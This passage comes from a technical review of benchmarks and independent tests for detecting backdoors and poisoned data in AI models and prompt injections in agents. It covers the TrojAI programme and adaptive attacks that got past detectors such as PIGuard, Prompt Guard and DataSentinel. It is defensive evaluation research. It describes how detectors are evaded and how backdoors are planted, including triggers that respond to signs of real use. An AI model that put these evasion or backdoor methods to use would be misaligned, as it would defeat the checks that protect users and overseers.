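A large σ₁ means that a small change in the input can strongly alter how the refusal signal depends on the weights. A backdoor trigger should bypass the refusal mechanism, so σ₁ should drop and ρ should be low. For the other behaviours, a sentiment signal replaces the refusal signal. Keeping only candidates with ρ of at most 0.80 removed most of the jailbreak strings and retained nearly all the planted triggers. However, the paper gives no counts for this result, and its method section sets the threshold at 0.70. Each plotted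 trigger is an average over attack families for one model size, so the test needs to be repeated with a threshold fixed in advance.

Two side effects of poisoning could help a defender. The Biden backdoor also responded to Donald Trump and Barack Obama, with success rates of up to 97%, so an auditor might find a concept trigger by testing related concepts. Poisoning also changed scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, by up to 10% relative to the clean control, while scores on three other general benchmarks barely changed. However, the defender in this scenario has no clean control to compare with.

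### PADBench and the comparison

*PEFTGuard* (Sun, Cong and colleagues, 2024) introduced PADBench, a set of 13,300 clean and backdoored adapters for testing detectors. An adapter is a small file of extra weights that changes how a large model behaves, and people share thousands of them online. The researchers' own detector is a classifier trained on the weights of some adapters and tested on others. It reached 99% to 100% accuracy in the main tests.

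Near-perfect scores like these deserve caution when the same team made the detector and the test. The number of adapters is also a poor guide to the amount of evidence, because the text attacks come from only four methods and results within a method are likely to be correlated. A better test is to leave one method out of training and see whether the detector still finds it. Sun and colleagues did this, and *Z-PEFT* (2026) does the same for a later detector on the same library, but the omitted method is still one of the same four.

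The table compares the six benchmarks. The numbers of trigger types are Hughes and colleagues' count and refer to open-ended text generation.

| Benchmark | Where the poison enters | Trigger types | Models | Poison rate | What it rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxScreen | Fine-tuning data | 5 | About 800, 1–70 billion parameters | 1%, 5% or 10%, mostly 10% | Detectors that recover triggers |
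| PADBench | Fine-tuning data for adapters | 4 | 13,300 adapters | Not varied | Detectors that inspect weights |
| BackdoorLLM | Fine-tuning data, weights, internal activity, prompts | 5 | 6 main models, up to 70 billion parameters | 50% in one safety test | Mainly attacks, with 7 defences |
| PoisonBench | Preference data | 1 | 22, 0.5–32 billion parameters | 3% or 5%, with some tests from 0.01% | Attacks |
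| ELBA-Bench | Fine-tuning data, prompts | 5 | 12, open and closed | Not varied | Attacks |
| PoisonForge | Fine-tuning data | 1 (the task itself) | 12, 2–32 billion parameters | 1%, with some tests at 2% | Attacks |

BackdoorLLM evaluates seven defences, although Hughes and colleagues write that it evaluates none. The defences are a small part of the benchmark, and none of them filters training data before use.

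### What happened when researchers ran data filters

Most test results for training-data filters come from attack papers, in which researchers try a few existing filters on poisoned data they made themselves. These tests are useful, but the researchers choose both the attack and the filters, and a weak filter makes their attack look stronger.

The perplexity check by Wu and colleagues is a good example. It caught at most 2.8% of the poison in any dataset. They used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to score equal numbers of poisoned and clean inputs. The median perplexity was 21 for poisoned multiple-choice questions and 25 for clean ones. For tweets, it was 59 for poisoned and 233 for clean. The trigger in the tweets was the topic of AI, and tweets about AI are probably written in more conventional language than the average tweet.

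They also tried a filter that flagged examples with high loss after two rounds of training on the poisoned data. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the answer in a training example. The area under the ROC curve was 0.029 for one dataset and 0.000 for the other two, so in those two practically every poisoned example had lower loss than every clean one. The model had learned the poison unusually well, perhaps because the planted answers were so uniform. As with the perplexity check, flagging low values instead might have worked, but a rule chosen after seeing the results needs to be tested on new attacks. The filter also requires the developer to train on the suspicious data first.

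Paraphrasing the poisoned questions with three language models removed some triggers but not others. Rare-word triggers disappeared completely, and invisible characters remained in at most 0.8% of examples. When the trigger was the topic of AI, it remained in at least 99.6% of examples, because a faithful paraphrase keeps the subject. Models trained on the paraphrased questions about AI still produced the attacker's answer at least 99.6% of the time.

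*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* describes an attack with another purpose. The poison makes a model more likely to reveal training questions that other people contributed. To find the 100 poisoned examples among the benign ones, the researchers ran three text-anomaly filters, each on the questions alone, the answers alone and both together. A language-model judge made a tenth configuration. They summarised the results with the F1 score,

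F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall),

which is high only if both precision and recall are high. The best filter, applied to the answers, had a precision of 0.369 and a recall of 0.388, for an F1 of 0.378. The judge's F1 was 0.024. The paper's text says that most configurations caught nothing, though its table shows this for five of the ten.

Like precision, F1 depends on the share of poison, so 0.378 is hard to compare with other results. By the measures used for other detectors, the best filter caught 39% of the poison at a false-positive rate of about 1.3%, which is better than many detectors of prompt injections. It would still have left about 60 poisoned examples, and 50 were enough for the attack to work. In one model, those 50 raised the share of training questions that an attacker could recover almost word for word to 3.7 times the rate without poison. The researchers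 did not retrain a model on the filtered data, so it is unclear how much the filter would have helped.

The researchers knew that about 2% of the examples were poisoned and set the anomaly filters to flag 2%, but a developer would not know this rate. They also removed duplicate texts before each test. On questions alone, one filter reached a recall of 0.400 with a precision of only 0.020. About two of its roughly 100 flags were correct, so the recall figure must be based on only about five distinct poisoned questions left in the test.

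### Test sets for prompt injection

Detectors of indirect prompt injection have their own test sets. Open-Prompt-Injection takes the text for one ordinary language task, such as spam detection, and inserts an instruction to do another, such as summarisation. The tester can then check which task the model performed. AgentDojo puts an agent in a simulated office, bank or travel service and plants instructions in the emails and web pages that its tools return. It records whether the agent finished the user's task and whether the agent did what the attacker wanted.

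A detector can therefore get two scores on AgentDojo, one for attacks stopped and one for tasks still completed. The second shows how much false alarms disrupt the agent's work, which a list of malicious texts cannot show. This matters because harmless tool outputs are full of instructions, such as a reminder to bring a laptop in a calendar entry or a request to click a link in a password message. In Liu's comparison, PIGuard's false alarms on such outputs would have blocked well over half of the tasks.

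A detector's score on one test set is also a poor predictor of its score on another. PIGuard caught nearly all the attacks in a benchmark it had partly been trained on but almost none in a different one, and a buyer who sees only the first result can't know this. Attackers who adapt to a detector evade it even more often.

### Where the benchmarks are thin

The most serious gap is pre-training. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) lists pre-training, instruction tuning, learning from human feedback and the prompt as places where an attacker can plant a backdoor. The six benchmarks cover the last three or close variants of them, but none poisons a pre-training corpus. Liu and colleagues left pre-training out on the assumption that attackers seldom have access to the data at that stage, but Graf and colleagues' estimate for web comments suggests that access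 is easier than that. Souly, Hu and their colleagues measured attacks in their pre-training experiments. Repeating those experiments to rate detectors would require a corpus with known poison and a great deal of computing.

This gap also makes the poison rates unrealistic for web data. Most ToxScreen models have 10% poison in their training data, while the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment were a far smaller share. Methods that look for a cluster of unusual items, or that flag a fixed share of the data, may work at 10% but be useless at the lower rate. Hughes and colleagues cite earlier work that found detection depends strongly on how intensively a model was poisoned.

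The public benchmarks cover a narrow range of attacks, and adding more models does not widen it. Many of the triggers are fixed words or phrases. PoisonForge and ToxScreen, both from 2026, add triggers that depend on the task, style or subject. ToxScreen also includes a 70-billion-parameter model, whereas many earlier tests stopped at 7 or 13 billion. But Hughes and colleagues consider their own attacks less worrying than backdoors that respond to a model's situation, such as signs that it is in real use. A detector that checks a list of candidate words would miss such a trigger.

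The data is almost entirely in English. It includes some code, such as a code-injection task in ELBA-Bench, but the benchmarks give a buyer little evidence of how well a detector would screen source code or Hindi web pages. Perplexity thresholds in particular are unlikely to transfer, because a language model trained mostly on English predicts other languages less accurately.

Finally, vendors can train their detectors on public test items, either deliberately or by downloading a large collection that happens to include them. Hughes and colleagues released all their models, and PADBench is a public library intended partly for training detectors. Public release lets other researchers find errors like the mismatched baseline in BackdoorLLM, but if a detector was trained on the test, a high score is weak evidence that it will catch new attacks. The TrojAI programme dealt with this by keeping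 its test models secret and running the detectors itself.

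## What did the US TrojAI programme learn from testing detectors independently?

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, set up TrojAI to find out whether software could detect a backdoor in a finished AI model. Work began in 2020. Research groups led by ARM, Peraton, SRI International and the International Computer Science Institute built the detectors. Staff from four other organisations, including the US standards agency NIST, tested the detectors.

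Detecting poisoned items within a training corpus was outside TrojAI's initial scope, apart from some limited exploration, according to the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026). According to IARPA's public summary of the programme, *TrojAI*, the huge public datasets behind modern AI are impractical to secure or monitor, and many developers start from a model that someone else has put online. A buyer of a data filter can use TrojAI's test procedure, but the programme's accuracy figures are for model scanners and don't show how well the filter works.

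### How a round worked

The programme ran in rounds, each with its own task. NIST's *TrojAI Test and Evaluation Documentation* lists the rounds, from image classification in June 2020 to a cybersecurity task in December 2024. The rounds in between covered language tasks, object detection, game-playing agents and malware classifiers.

For each round, the testers first trained the models that the detectors would judge. Over the whole programme they made 19,264 models, about half of them with a trojan, and set aside another 28,235 that were surplus or not accurate enough.

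In the early image rounds, the models learned to recognise traffic signs pasted onto street scenes. To poison a model, the testers added a trigger, such as a coloured polygon, to some pictures of one sign and labelled them as a different sign. They often added the same trigger to other signs but kept those labels correct. The model then learned to make the mistake for one sign only, so a scanner that tested the trigger on any other sign would detect nothing unusual. Some triggers worked only in one position or one colour, and others were photo filters that changed the whole picture.

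In SIGNAL Media's *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves ‘Massive Scientific Impact’*, the programme's manager, Kristopher Reese, estimated that attacks on some of the test models succeeded 90% to 95% of the time. A detector that missed those models therefore missed working backdoors, whereas it is not certain that the backdoors in every public benchmark work.

The testers then split the models into three sets. In the February 2021 round, they gave the teams 1,007 training models, each labelled clean or poisoned. They kept the 288 test models and 288 holdout models secret as sequestered data. They needed the holdout set because teams saw their test score after every submission and could gradually tune their detectors to the test set. Later rounds had fewer training models, in some cases only one clean and one poisoned.

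A submission went through these steps:

1. The team packed its detector, with all the software it needed, into a container (a single file that runs the same way on another computer) and uploaded it to a shared folder.
2. If the team wanted a quick check first, a "smoke-test" server ran the container on a few public training models to see whether it crashed.
3. The testers' software looked for new containers about every ten minutes and copied each one to a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own share of memory and processors.
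4. It cut the machine's network connections and ran the detector, which gave each secret model a probability of containing a trojan.
5. It scored the answers, posted the result on a public leaderboard and sent the logs to that team alone. The team could submit again after roughly 12 hours.

The isolation protected government computers from untrusted code and prevented detectors from sending out the secret models or getting outside help. The testers had considered letting teams run the test themselves, which would have been easier because research code tends to need supervision. They decided against it because people could then have examined the models by hand, and the aim was an automatic detector. For official results, the container also had to include a way to retrain the detector on new models, so that others could use it after the round.

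According to NIST's *Results*, a guide to the leaderboard, a score is evidence of a detector's performance only on the dataset used, not of its general quality.

### Why the main score changed

Cross-entropy was the main score at first. Teams soon learned to improve it without finding more trojans, for example by avoiding probabilities close to 0 or 1, which limited the penalty for confident mistakes. In the September 2022 round, one team cut its cross-entropy from 0.35 to 0.26 over about 14 submissions, while its area under the ROC curve rose only from 0.959 to 0.966.

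A more extreme case comes from the December 2022 round, which tested detectors on classifiers of malicious PDF files. One team allowed its detector only two answers, 0 and 0.92, and got the best cross-entropy of the round, 0.147, with an area of 0.958. A detector would get those two scores if it flagged all 60 poisoned models and 5 of the 60 clean ones. Another submission had a worse cross-entropy, 0.244, but an area of 0.992. It would probably be more useful to a buyer, who could raise its threshold to reduce false alarms. The two-answer detector has no threshold to adjust, so its false-positive rate stays at about 8%.

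The testers eventually made the area under the ROC curve the main score. When they later chose detectors to study, they normally required both an area of at least 0.85 and a cross-entropy below 0.5, to exclude detectors that did well on one measure but badly on the other.

Neither measure is the true-positive rate at a stated false-positive rate. The secret sets were also too small to support a strict claim about false alarms. A detector that flagged none of the 60 clean PDF classifiers could still have a false-positive rate of almost 5%, using the 95% upper confidence limit.

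### When a clean model looks poisoned

In these tests, a "clean" model was one in which the testers had not planted a trojan, even if it behaved badly. A badly trained model may regularly mistake one traffic sign for another, which looks much like the effect of a trojan. False positives of this kind were a major problem throughout the programme, and teams had to write filters to remove them.

Adversarial examples, the altered inputs used in evasion attacks, caused a similar problem. When a scanner finds a small image patch that makes a model give the wrong answer, the patch may be a planted trigger or may exploit a weakness that nobody put there.

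Reese and colleagues use the name "natural trojans" for weaknesses that a model picks up from ordinary training data. For example, a model that has nearly always seen cows on grass may rely on the grass to recognise a cow. An attacker could exploit such a shortcut much like a planted trigger. Flagging the model counts as a false positive in the test, but a buyer might well want to know about the weakness. Certifiers would have to decide whether a detector should find only tampering or any weakness an attacker could use.

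To keep the labels meaningful, the testers set minimum accuracy levels and trained the models to resist adversarial examples. One analysis of the February and April 2021 rounds found a possible link between this training and how well the best detector did, although the effect looked small. Another analysis of the April round found that the choice of training method shifted accuracy by no more than 2%. In the March 2021 round, some models labelled clean turned out to be poisoned, and the testers left that round out of their later study.

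### Old detectors on new models

A detector can be over-specialised, working on one round's models but not on another's. To measure this, the testers took detectors from the image rounds of August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021 and ran each on the models from all three. The rounds were similar, since the models in each classified traffic signs.

Detectors still transferred poorly to later rounds. The best ones from August 2020 did well on their own round but kept little of that performance on the next two. The ARM-UCSD team's December 2020 submissions did well on that round's models but poorly on those from August and February. Some of the Perspecta-PurdueRutgers team's December submissions also worked on the August models, but none worked well on the February ones.

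That team's February detectors did better throughout. Some worked well on the August models and reasonably well on the December ones, which the testers count as a success for the programme. But by then the team had been able to study both earlier rounds. A buyer is more interested in how well a detector works on models made after it was finished, and those results were weak.

Outdated software hindered a longer comparison. When the testers tried older detectors on the September 2022 models, those detectors could not load the files because the underlying software library had changed. A certificate for a particular version of a detector could become useless for the same reason, even without a new attack.

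Over-fitting is a different fault, in which a detector has in effect memorised the models its developers trained it on. The testers looked for it in the February 2021 round by comparing scores on the training, test and holdout sets. Three early submissions from Perspecta-PurdueRutgers scored very well on the training models but poorly on the test and holdout sets, which were secret. The team's next version did worse on the training models but better on the secret ones, well enough to pass the round. If the team had been free to report results on the public training models, the earlier versions would have looked better than the one that passed.

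Test scores were not noticeably better than holdout scores. This suggests that the teams had not learned the secret test set through repeated submissions, and the waiting time and limited feedback may have prevented it. The published comparison covers only a few teams in one round. The holdout models were also generated in the same way as the test models, so a good holdout score is only weak evidence that a detector can find other kinds of trojan.

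### Which trojans the good detectors missed

The testers also studied which properties of a model made a trojan hard to find. They recorded whether each detector that had done well in a round judged each secret model correctly. They then fitted a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the model's settings, to predict those results, and measured how much each setting mattered. The table gives some of the larger differences.

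| Round | Models that were hard to judge | Correct on these | Correct on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2021, finding names in text | One type of single-word trigger | 47% | 90% |
| January 2022, mixed language tasks | Phrase trigger in name-finding models | 32% | 86% |
| August 2022, object detection | Trigger that changes an object's label | 67% | 89% |
| August 2022, object detection | Four or more passes through the training data | 75% | 94% |
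| September 2022, image classification | Fewer than 15 classes | 76% | 87% |

The 25 detectors in the January 2022 row had an average area under the ROC curve of 0.88, but this average doesn't show that they missed about two thirds of the models with one kind of trigger.

The type of trigger also mattered in the September 2022 round: detectors found photo filters applied to the whole picture more easily than small local changes, and accuracy on poisoned models fell by more than 20% without a filter. For the August 2022 round, the "rest" in the table includes clean models. Among poisoned models alone, the detectors correctly identified about 67% of those with the label-changing trigger and about 93% of the others, the latter calculated from the published figures.

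Some differences in accuracy were specific to one team. In September 2022, the Perspecta-IUB detectors correctly classified 95% of the models built on ResNet-50, a common image network, but only 67% of those built on the smaller MobileNet v2. Averaged over all teams, network type had little effect, so a buyer would need results by network type for the specific detector on offer.

The published margins of error for these results are too small. For the label-changing trigger, the margin is 1.8 percentage points on 2,519 judgements. But those judgements come from 70 detectors that all examined the same 36 models, and many of the detectors were successive versions from one team. If all 70 had succeeded or failed together on each model, the margin would be about 15 points. The true margin is between the two. The gap between 67% and 93% is probably real, but many smaller differences in the study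 may not be.

The results also call for caution because the testers analysed around 300 models in the February 2021 round, when the settings they could control allowed about 900 million. Some findings also reversed between rounds. For example, less accurate models were harder to judge in February 2021, but more accurate ones were harder in September 2022. Reese and colleagues suggest that changes in the detectors or in the make-up of the datasets may explain this. The study is more useful for choosing which conditions to include in a test than for deciding which conditions are safe.

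### Combining detectors from several teams

Since different detectors miss different trojans, combining them might catch more. The testers cite the Marquis de Condorcet's 1785 result that a jury's majority vote becomes almost certain to be right as the jury grows, provided that each member judges independently and is right more often than not.

For the first nine rounds, the testers used two statistical models to combine the answers of the better detectors. One of the two combinations beat every individual detector in all nine rounds on the test sets, but in only five on the holdout sets. In the question-answering round of September 2021, one combination went from a cross-entropy of 0.334 on the test set to 0.701 on the holdout set, slightly worse than always answering 50%. On average, the scores of the best individual detectors changed by 14% between the two sets, and those of the two combinations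 by 51% and 60%.

The testers attributed this to over-fitting. They seem to have fitted the combinations on the test results, which would have inflated the combinations' test scores. The detectors also tended to give similar answers. The average correlation between two detectors' answers ranged from 0.68 to 0.87, so adding another detector often brought little new information. A certifier with only one secret set would have picked the combination in every round, and would have been wrong in four of the nine.

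A second study combined detectors using a different method, random forests, and reached a more favourable conclusion. It found that combinations could improve detection, particularly when they included detectors from several teams. This is one reason for a programme to fund competing approaches, because one vendor's detectors are likely to fail on the same cases.

### Large language models

TrojAI's good results come mostly from small models. The three rounds on large language models, including one on repair, used only 194 of the 19,264 models, and the largest of these had 9 billion parameters.

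In the first of these rounds, in April 2024, some triggers were too easy to find. One was the phrase "mercury laboratory thermometer". Those words appeared together so often in the training data that the poisoned model would complete the phrase when given only "mercury". A detector could therefore find the trigger by prompting the model to continue a text. The round had only 12 secret models, too few for the testers to analyse.

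The testers then made the planted behaviour less predictable. One later model answered the user's question correctly, then began advertising an invented product related to the question. The trigger was still a fixed word or phrase, but the response was different each time, so detectors had no standard output to search for.

The October 2024 round tested the submitted detectors on 136 secret models. The detectors ranked the models little better than chance, with areas under the ROC curve below 0.6, and their probability estimates were far too confident, with cross-entropies above 1.0.

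The programme's two main detection methods were both hard to scale. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights, but in a very large model a trojan's traces are too faint to stand out. Trigger inversion works backwards from a suspected bad behaviour to an input that causes it, and Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the more successful method in the competition. With images, a scanner can change the pixels slightly, check whether this moves the model towards the bad behaviour, and continue in that direction. Text can't be changed in such small steps, and the number of possible texts is enormous.

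Reese and colleagues call large language models an unsolved security problem and traditional detection methods obsolete. That is a strong conclusion to draw from so few models, although the test conditions were fairly favourable to the detectors. The triggers were fixed strings, and the testers had fine-tuned existing models instead of training new ones, which they say makes weight analysis easier because a detector can compare the result with the original. Microsoft and Khilar published their scanners in 2026, after the competition had ended, so these results don't establish how well newer tools would do.

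Researchers also ran TrojAI detection methods on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attacks on widely used systems. This is mildly reassuring for small image classifiers, but it is very weak evidence for language models, because the methods did little better than chance on them.

### Removing a trojan after finding it

IARPA extended the programme in 2022 to include repair, because throwing away an expensive model is often impractical. The testers scored repair tools with a measure they called fidelity:

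fidelity = [ (ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before ] × [ accuracy after / accuracy before ],

where ASR is the attack success rate. A tool scores 1 if it removes the trojan completely and leaves the model's ordinary accuracy unchanged. For language models, the testers replaced accuracy with the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

On a late leaderboard for language models, the best entry had an average fidelity of 0.52, while the example container that NIST gave teams as a template scored 0.45. An average near 0.5 is less impressive than it sounds, because the first factor in the fidelity score is fixed at 1 for clean models, so a tool that does nothing gets a full score on every clean model in the set. Another team cut the average attack success rate to about 40%, compared with 66% for the best entry, but its repaired models scored only 25% on MMLU, which is what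 guessing would give.

Reese and colleagues conclude that completely removing a trojan remains an unsolved problem and that a defender can't be sure a repaired model is clean. A buyer who finds a trojan would usually be safer using another model, if there is one.

### Attackers in the test, and a proposed certification body

The testers finished each round's models before the detectors arrived, and the procedure had no step in which an attacker studied a submitted detector and built new models to evade it. The testers did try to make the rounds hard, and they changed their approach between rounds, as they did after the "mercury" trigger. While preparing a round on Android malware classifiers, they also ran existing detection methods on their own poisoned models. The best method had an area under the curve of 0.87 overall but only 0.62 against one way of choosing the trigger.

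TrojAI's scores therefore describe attackers who do not know which detector they face. In discussing repair, Reese and colleagues acknowledge more broadly that adaptive attacks easily break defences based on rules of thumb. The test harness could support tests against attackers who know the detector, since the testers already had working copies of the detectors and the means to train new models. Such tests would take more computing time, because a simple image model took 5 to 10 hours to train on one high-end graphics chip and an attacker would need many attempts.

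The final report recommends that organisations use a dedicated red team (people who attack a system to test it) or a certification body to examine AI models before critical use. Reese told SIGNAL Media that he would like an organisation to act as a sort of "Underwriters Lab" for AI models, referring to the US company that safety-tests electrical goods. Government buyers could then check a model from industry before accepting it.

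Under this proposal, a certifier would need detectors to certify models. For the small image and malware classifiers in TrojAI, it could at least have used some of the detectors to decide which models to examine more closely. For large language models, the October 2024 round produced no detectors that would have helped much.

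## How do detectors fare against attackers who adapt to them?

An adaptive attacker, unlike the TrojAI testers, studies the detector first and then changes the attack to evade it. Real attackers can often do this because many vendors publish their detectors for download or sell access to anyone. Detectors that do well on static test sets, which don't include adaptive attacks, have often failed once somebody tried to evade them.

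### How an adaptive test is designed

The tester begins with a threat model, a written statement of what the attacker knows, what they can change and query, and what resources they have. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels of access. An attacker with white-box access has the weights and can calculate how each change to an input would affect the result. The other two levels are black-box, where the attacker can only submit inputs and see either the output with a numerical score or the final output alone.

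Attackers also benefit from knowing how a detector works. MELON, for example, detects prompt injections by running an agent a second time on a different task and comparing its actions in the two runs. An automated attack given no information about MELON succeeded in 76% of cases with one model. When Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker the MELON paper and implementation details, the rate rose to 95%. A test that keeps the method secret may therefore overstate how well the detector will work once its documentation is public.

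The tester must also limit what the attacker can change, or the attacker may win by altering something no outsider could reach. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) let their automated attacker rewrite one tool response or a few ordinary files, but not the privileged files that configure the agent. Automatic checks reject any attack that breaks these rules.

Feedback matters as much as the number of attempts. In an experiment by Wallace and colleagues, an attacker who saw the result of each attempt before writing the next succeeded more often than one who made the same number of independent attempts, and this lead tended to grow with the number of queries. A budget of "500 queries" is therefore incomplete unless the tester also says what the attacker learns from each query. Reporting the attacker's success at several budgets is most useful, because a detector that withstands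 20 queries may fail after 200.

An attack should count only if it passes the detector and also achieves its goal. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *DataSentinel*, provide an example of why both conditions are needed. They used a language model trained to resist planted instructions both as a detector and as the model to be protected, and optimised attacks against the pair. The detector missed 99% of the attacks, but only 5% of the missed ones made the protected model do the attacker's task, so the combined success rate was

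0.99 × 0.05 ≈ 5%.

Judged by the miss rate alone, the detector would seem to have failed badly. The attacks lowered the model's score on the user's own task from 0.65 to 0.45, so the result would look much worse if the attacker's goal were sabotage. The threat model therefore has to state the attacker's goal before the test starts.

The tester should also run the same attack with the detector switched off. Nasr and colleagues' automated attack on an agent based on GPT-5 Mini succeeded in 75% of cases both with and without Meta's Prompt Guard, so the detector can't be credited with the 25% that failed.

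Finally, someone has to check that attacks scored as successful actually succeeded, because automated attackers optimize whatever score the tester gives them. One automated attacker in *The Attacker Moves Second* earned high scores just by repeating a string many times. The researchers checked all their attacks by hand to make sure that they had not merely exploited the scoring.

### Earlier lessons from images and spam filters

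Researchers learned to test detectors against adaptive attacks through work on image classifiers. In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined ten published methods for detecting adversarial examples and got past all ten by searching for images that fooled both the classifier and the detector. Several of the methods relied on statistical oddities that came from the attacks then in use, and a new attack could avoid them. The methods' inventors had assumed these oddities were typical of all adversarial examples.

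Pang Wei Koh, Jacob Steinhardt and Percy Liang found much the same for training data in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018). They tested data sanitisation, which filters out unusual examples before training. The filters stopped older attacks that took no account of them. The researchers then searched for the most damaging poison that would still pass the filters. Poisoning 3% of the training data this way raised a spam classifier's error rate from 3% to 24%.

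Nasr and colleagues argue that researchers largely stopped testing defences against attackers who adapt to them when they turned to language models. Many went back to testing defences on fixed lists of old attacks, or ran a standard attack program on a small budget, without adapting it to the defence.

### Twelve defences and four detectors

Nasr and colleagues, a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. For each defence, they chose the methods they thought most likely to work. These adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve, whereas most of the original papers had reported attack success rates close to zero.

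Four of the twelve were stand-alone detectors that screen what an agent reads: Prompt Guard, PIGuard, a detector from Protect AI, and Google's Model Armor. Model Armor is proprietary, and the other three are small language models fine-tuned on a mix of harmless text and known attacks.

The researchers tested them on 80 cases from AgentDojo, the simulated workplace described earlier. One language model wrote candidate attacks and another rated the results from 1 to 10. The attacker also received the detector's decision and confidence score, and could make up to 800 queries per case. The table gives the results with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the protected model. The fixed attack is a single template that comes with AgentDojo.

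| Detector | Success of the fixed attack | Success of the adaptive attack | Median queries to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |
| Prompt Guard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |

The medians leave out cases in which the attacker never succeeded, and the Protect AI row omits some attack tasks that did not suit that detector. Even so, the detectors made the attacker work two to four times as long but seldom prevented success. PIGuard let through none of the fixed attacks, so a buyer who saw only that result would have had no warning that adaptive attacks succeeded 71% of the time.

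PIGuard was the most resistant of the four, but the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it as without it. This fits PIGuard's high false-alarm rate, reported in an earlier section. A detector can resist attacks by flagging nearly everything, and Nasr and colleagues doubt that PIGuard would remain resistant at a false-positive rate that users would accept. Reports of adaptive results therefore need to state the detector's operating point, just as reports of ordinary accuracy do.

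Many of the successful attacks looked like routine office messages, so a detector would have to flag many genuine messages to catch them. The attacks also got past combinations of detectors.

Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful, because they are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. Their results support this most strongly for PIGuard. Protect AI's detector halved the success rate of the fixed attack, but Prompt Guard and Model Armor barely changed it. The fixed attack used only one template, so these two may well do better against other unsophisticated attacks.

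### People against automated search

Nasr and colleagues also ran a public contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Contestants could watch the agent's reasoning and actions after each attempt, but nobody told them that a detector might be present. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them.

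That comparison favours the people because it pools the efforts of hundreds of contestants but counts only a single run of the search. The researchers found that results varied a lot between runs, so several runs would probably have broken more scenarios. Only three contestants tried all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than it. In October 2025, automated attacks were thus already about as good as a strong individual, but much less successful than all the contestants combined.

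The contest also shows that success rates per submission can be misleading. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without a detector and 23.8% succeeded with Prompt Guard. Prompt Guard is unlikely to have helped the attackers. More likely, the rate rose because contestants won prizes for the shortest successful text, so those who had found one kept submitting trimmed versions of it.

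### DataSentinel, tested three times

The detector DataSentinel shows how much the result of an adaptive test depends on who runs it. DataSentinel asks a small language model to repeat a secret random string while ignoring the text under inspection. If the text contains instructions, the model tends to follow them instead of repeating the string, and DataSentinel flags the text. Liu and colleagues trained this model to be unusually easy to distract, and included attacks optimised to evade it in the training.

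In its original evaluation, DataSentinel flagged at most 1% of the clean samples for any task and missed at most 7% of the existing attacks. Its developers then tested it against three adaptive attacks of their own. The strongest assumed an attacker who had full access to the weights of both the detector and the protected model, and lacked only the secret string. DataSentinel missed at most 6% of the attacks on six of the seven user tasks.

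On the seventh task it missed 87%. The user's task and the attacker's planted task were both to judge whether a text was positive or negative, so the attacker could alter the text until the model gave the desired answer, without planting an instruction. This is ordinary evasion, which is notoriously hard to detect, and Liu and colleagues acknowledged it as a limit of their method.

Two other teams then got past DataSentinel on tasks where it had looked strong. Nasr and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an attacking model on the scores from its repeated attempts, and gave it the section of the DataSentinel paper that explains how the detector works. The attacking model bypassed the detector in every case, and the protected model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence.

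*How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks that needed neither the model's weights nor automated optimisation. Detection fell to as little as 1.5% and the attacks succeeded up to 88% of the time, though results in other settings were less severe. Choudhary and colleagues trace the weakness to the detector's design. The detector has to obey planted text in order to detect it, so an attacker can partly control what the detector does. Training it to be more obedient made this worse.

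Liu and colleagues made a more serious attempt than most developers to test their detector, DataSentinel, against adaptive attacks. But their strongest attack ran for 50 rounds of optimisation, while the standard version of the same method runs for 500, according to Nasr and colleagues. Liu and colleagues also wrote an attack by hand, using an idea close to the one Choudhary and colleagues later used, and DataSentinel caught every instance. A failed attack is weak evidence that the idea behind it cannot work, because a different wording may succeed. Developers also have less reason than outsiders to keep trying after their detector has withstood an attack.

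### When evasion weakens the attack

An attack can lose strength when the attacker disguises it. Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) report the best example in *Localize-and-Detect*. They use a scanner for the kind of poisoning in their earlier PoisonForge benchmark, where a particular task triggers the planted content.

The scanner compares a fine-tuned model with the original. It first picks, from a list of 141 tasks, the three on which the two models' predictions differ most. It then collects 90 answers per task from the fine-tuned model and looks for strings that recur in them but never appear in the original model's answers. It flags the model if any such string occurs in at least 60% of the answers.

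In the main test, the researchers called an attack successful if the planted content appeared in at least 60% of answers. The scanner found the poison and named the right task in 45 of 53 successful attacks on Llama models. It also flagged one of 30 clean models. It did much worse on weak attacks, but missing those matters less to a buyer if the planted content rarely appears.

The researchers then tested the scanner against an attacker who knew that it counts recurring strings. This attacker expressed the planted content in several ways so that no single string would stand out. The researchers trained twelve models, applying two versions of the attack in each of six settings. The attack still worked in only two of the models, and the scanner detected both. The attack success rate fell in all twelve, with a median drop of 56 percentage points.

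The attacker wants the content to keep appearing, and that is nearly what the scanner measures. An attacker who spreads the content over several wordings to avoid the scanner gives the model fewer examples of each one to learn from. A detector of prompt injections lacks this advantage, because a language model may follow a polite office message as readily as a crude command, and an attacker can easily switch between the two.

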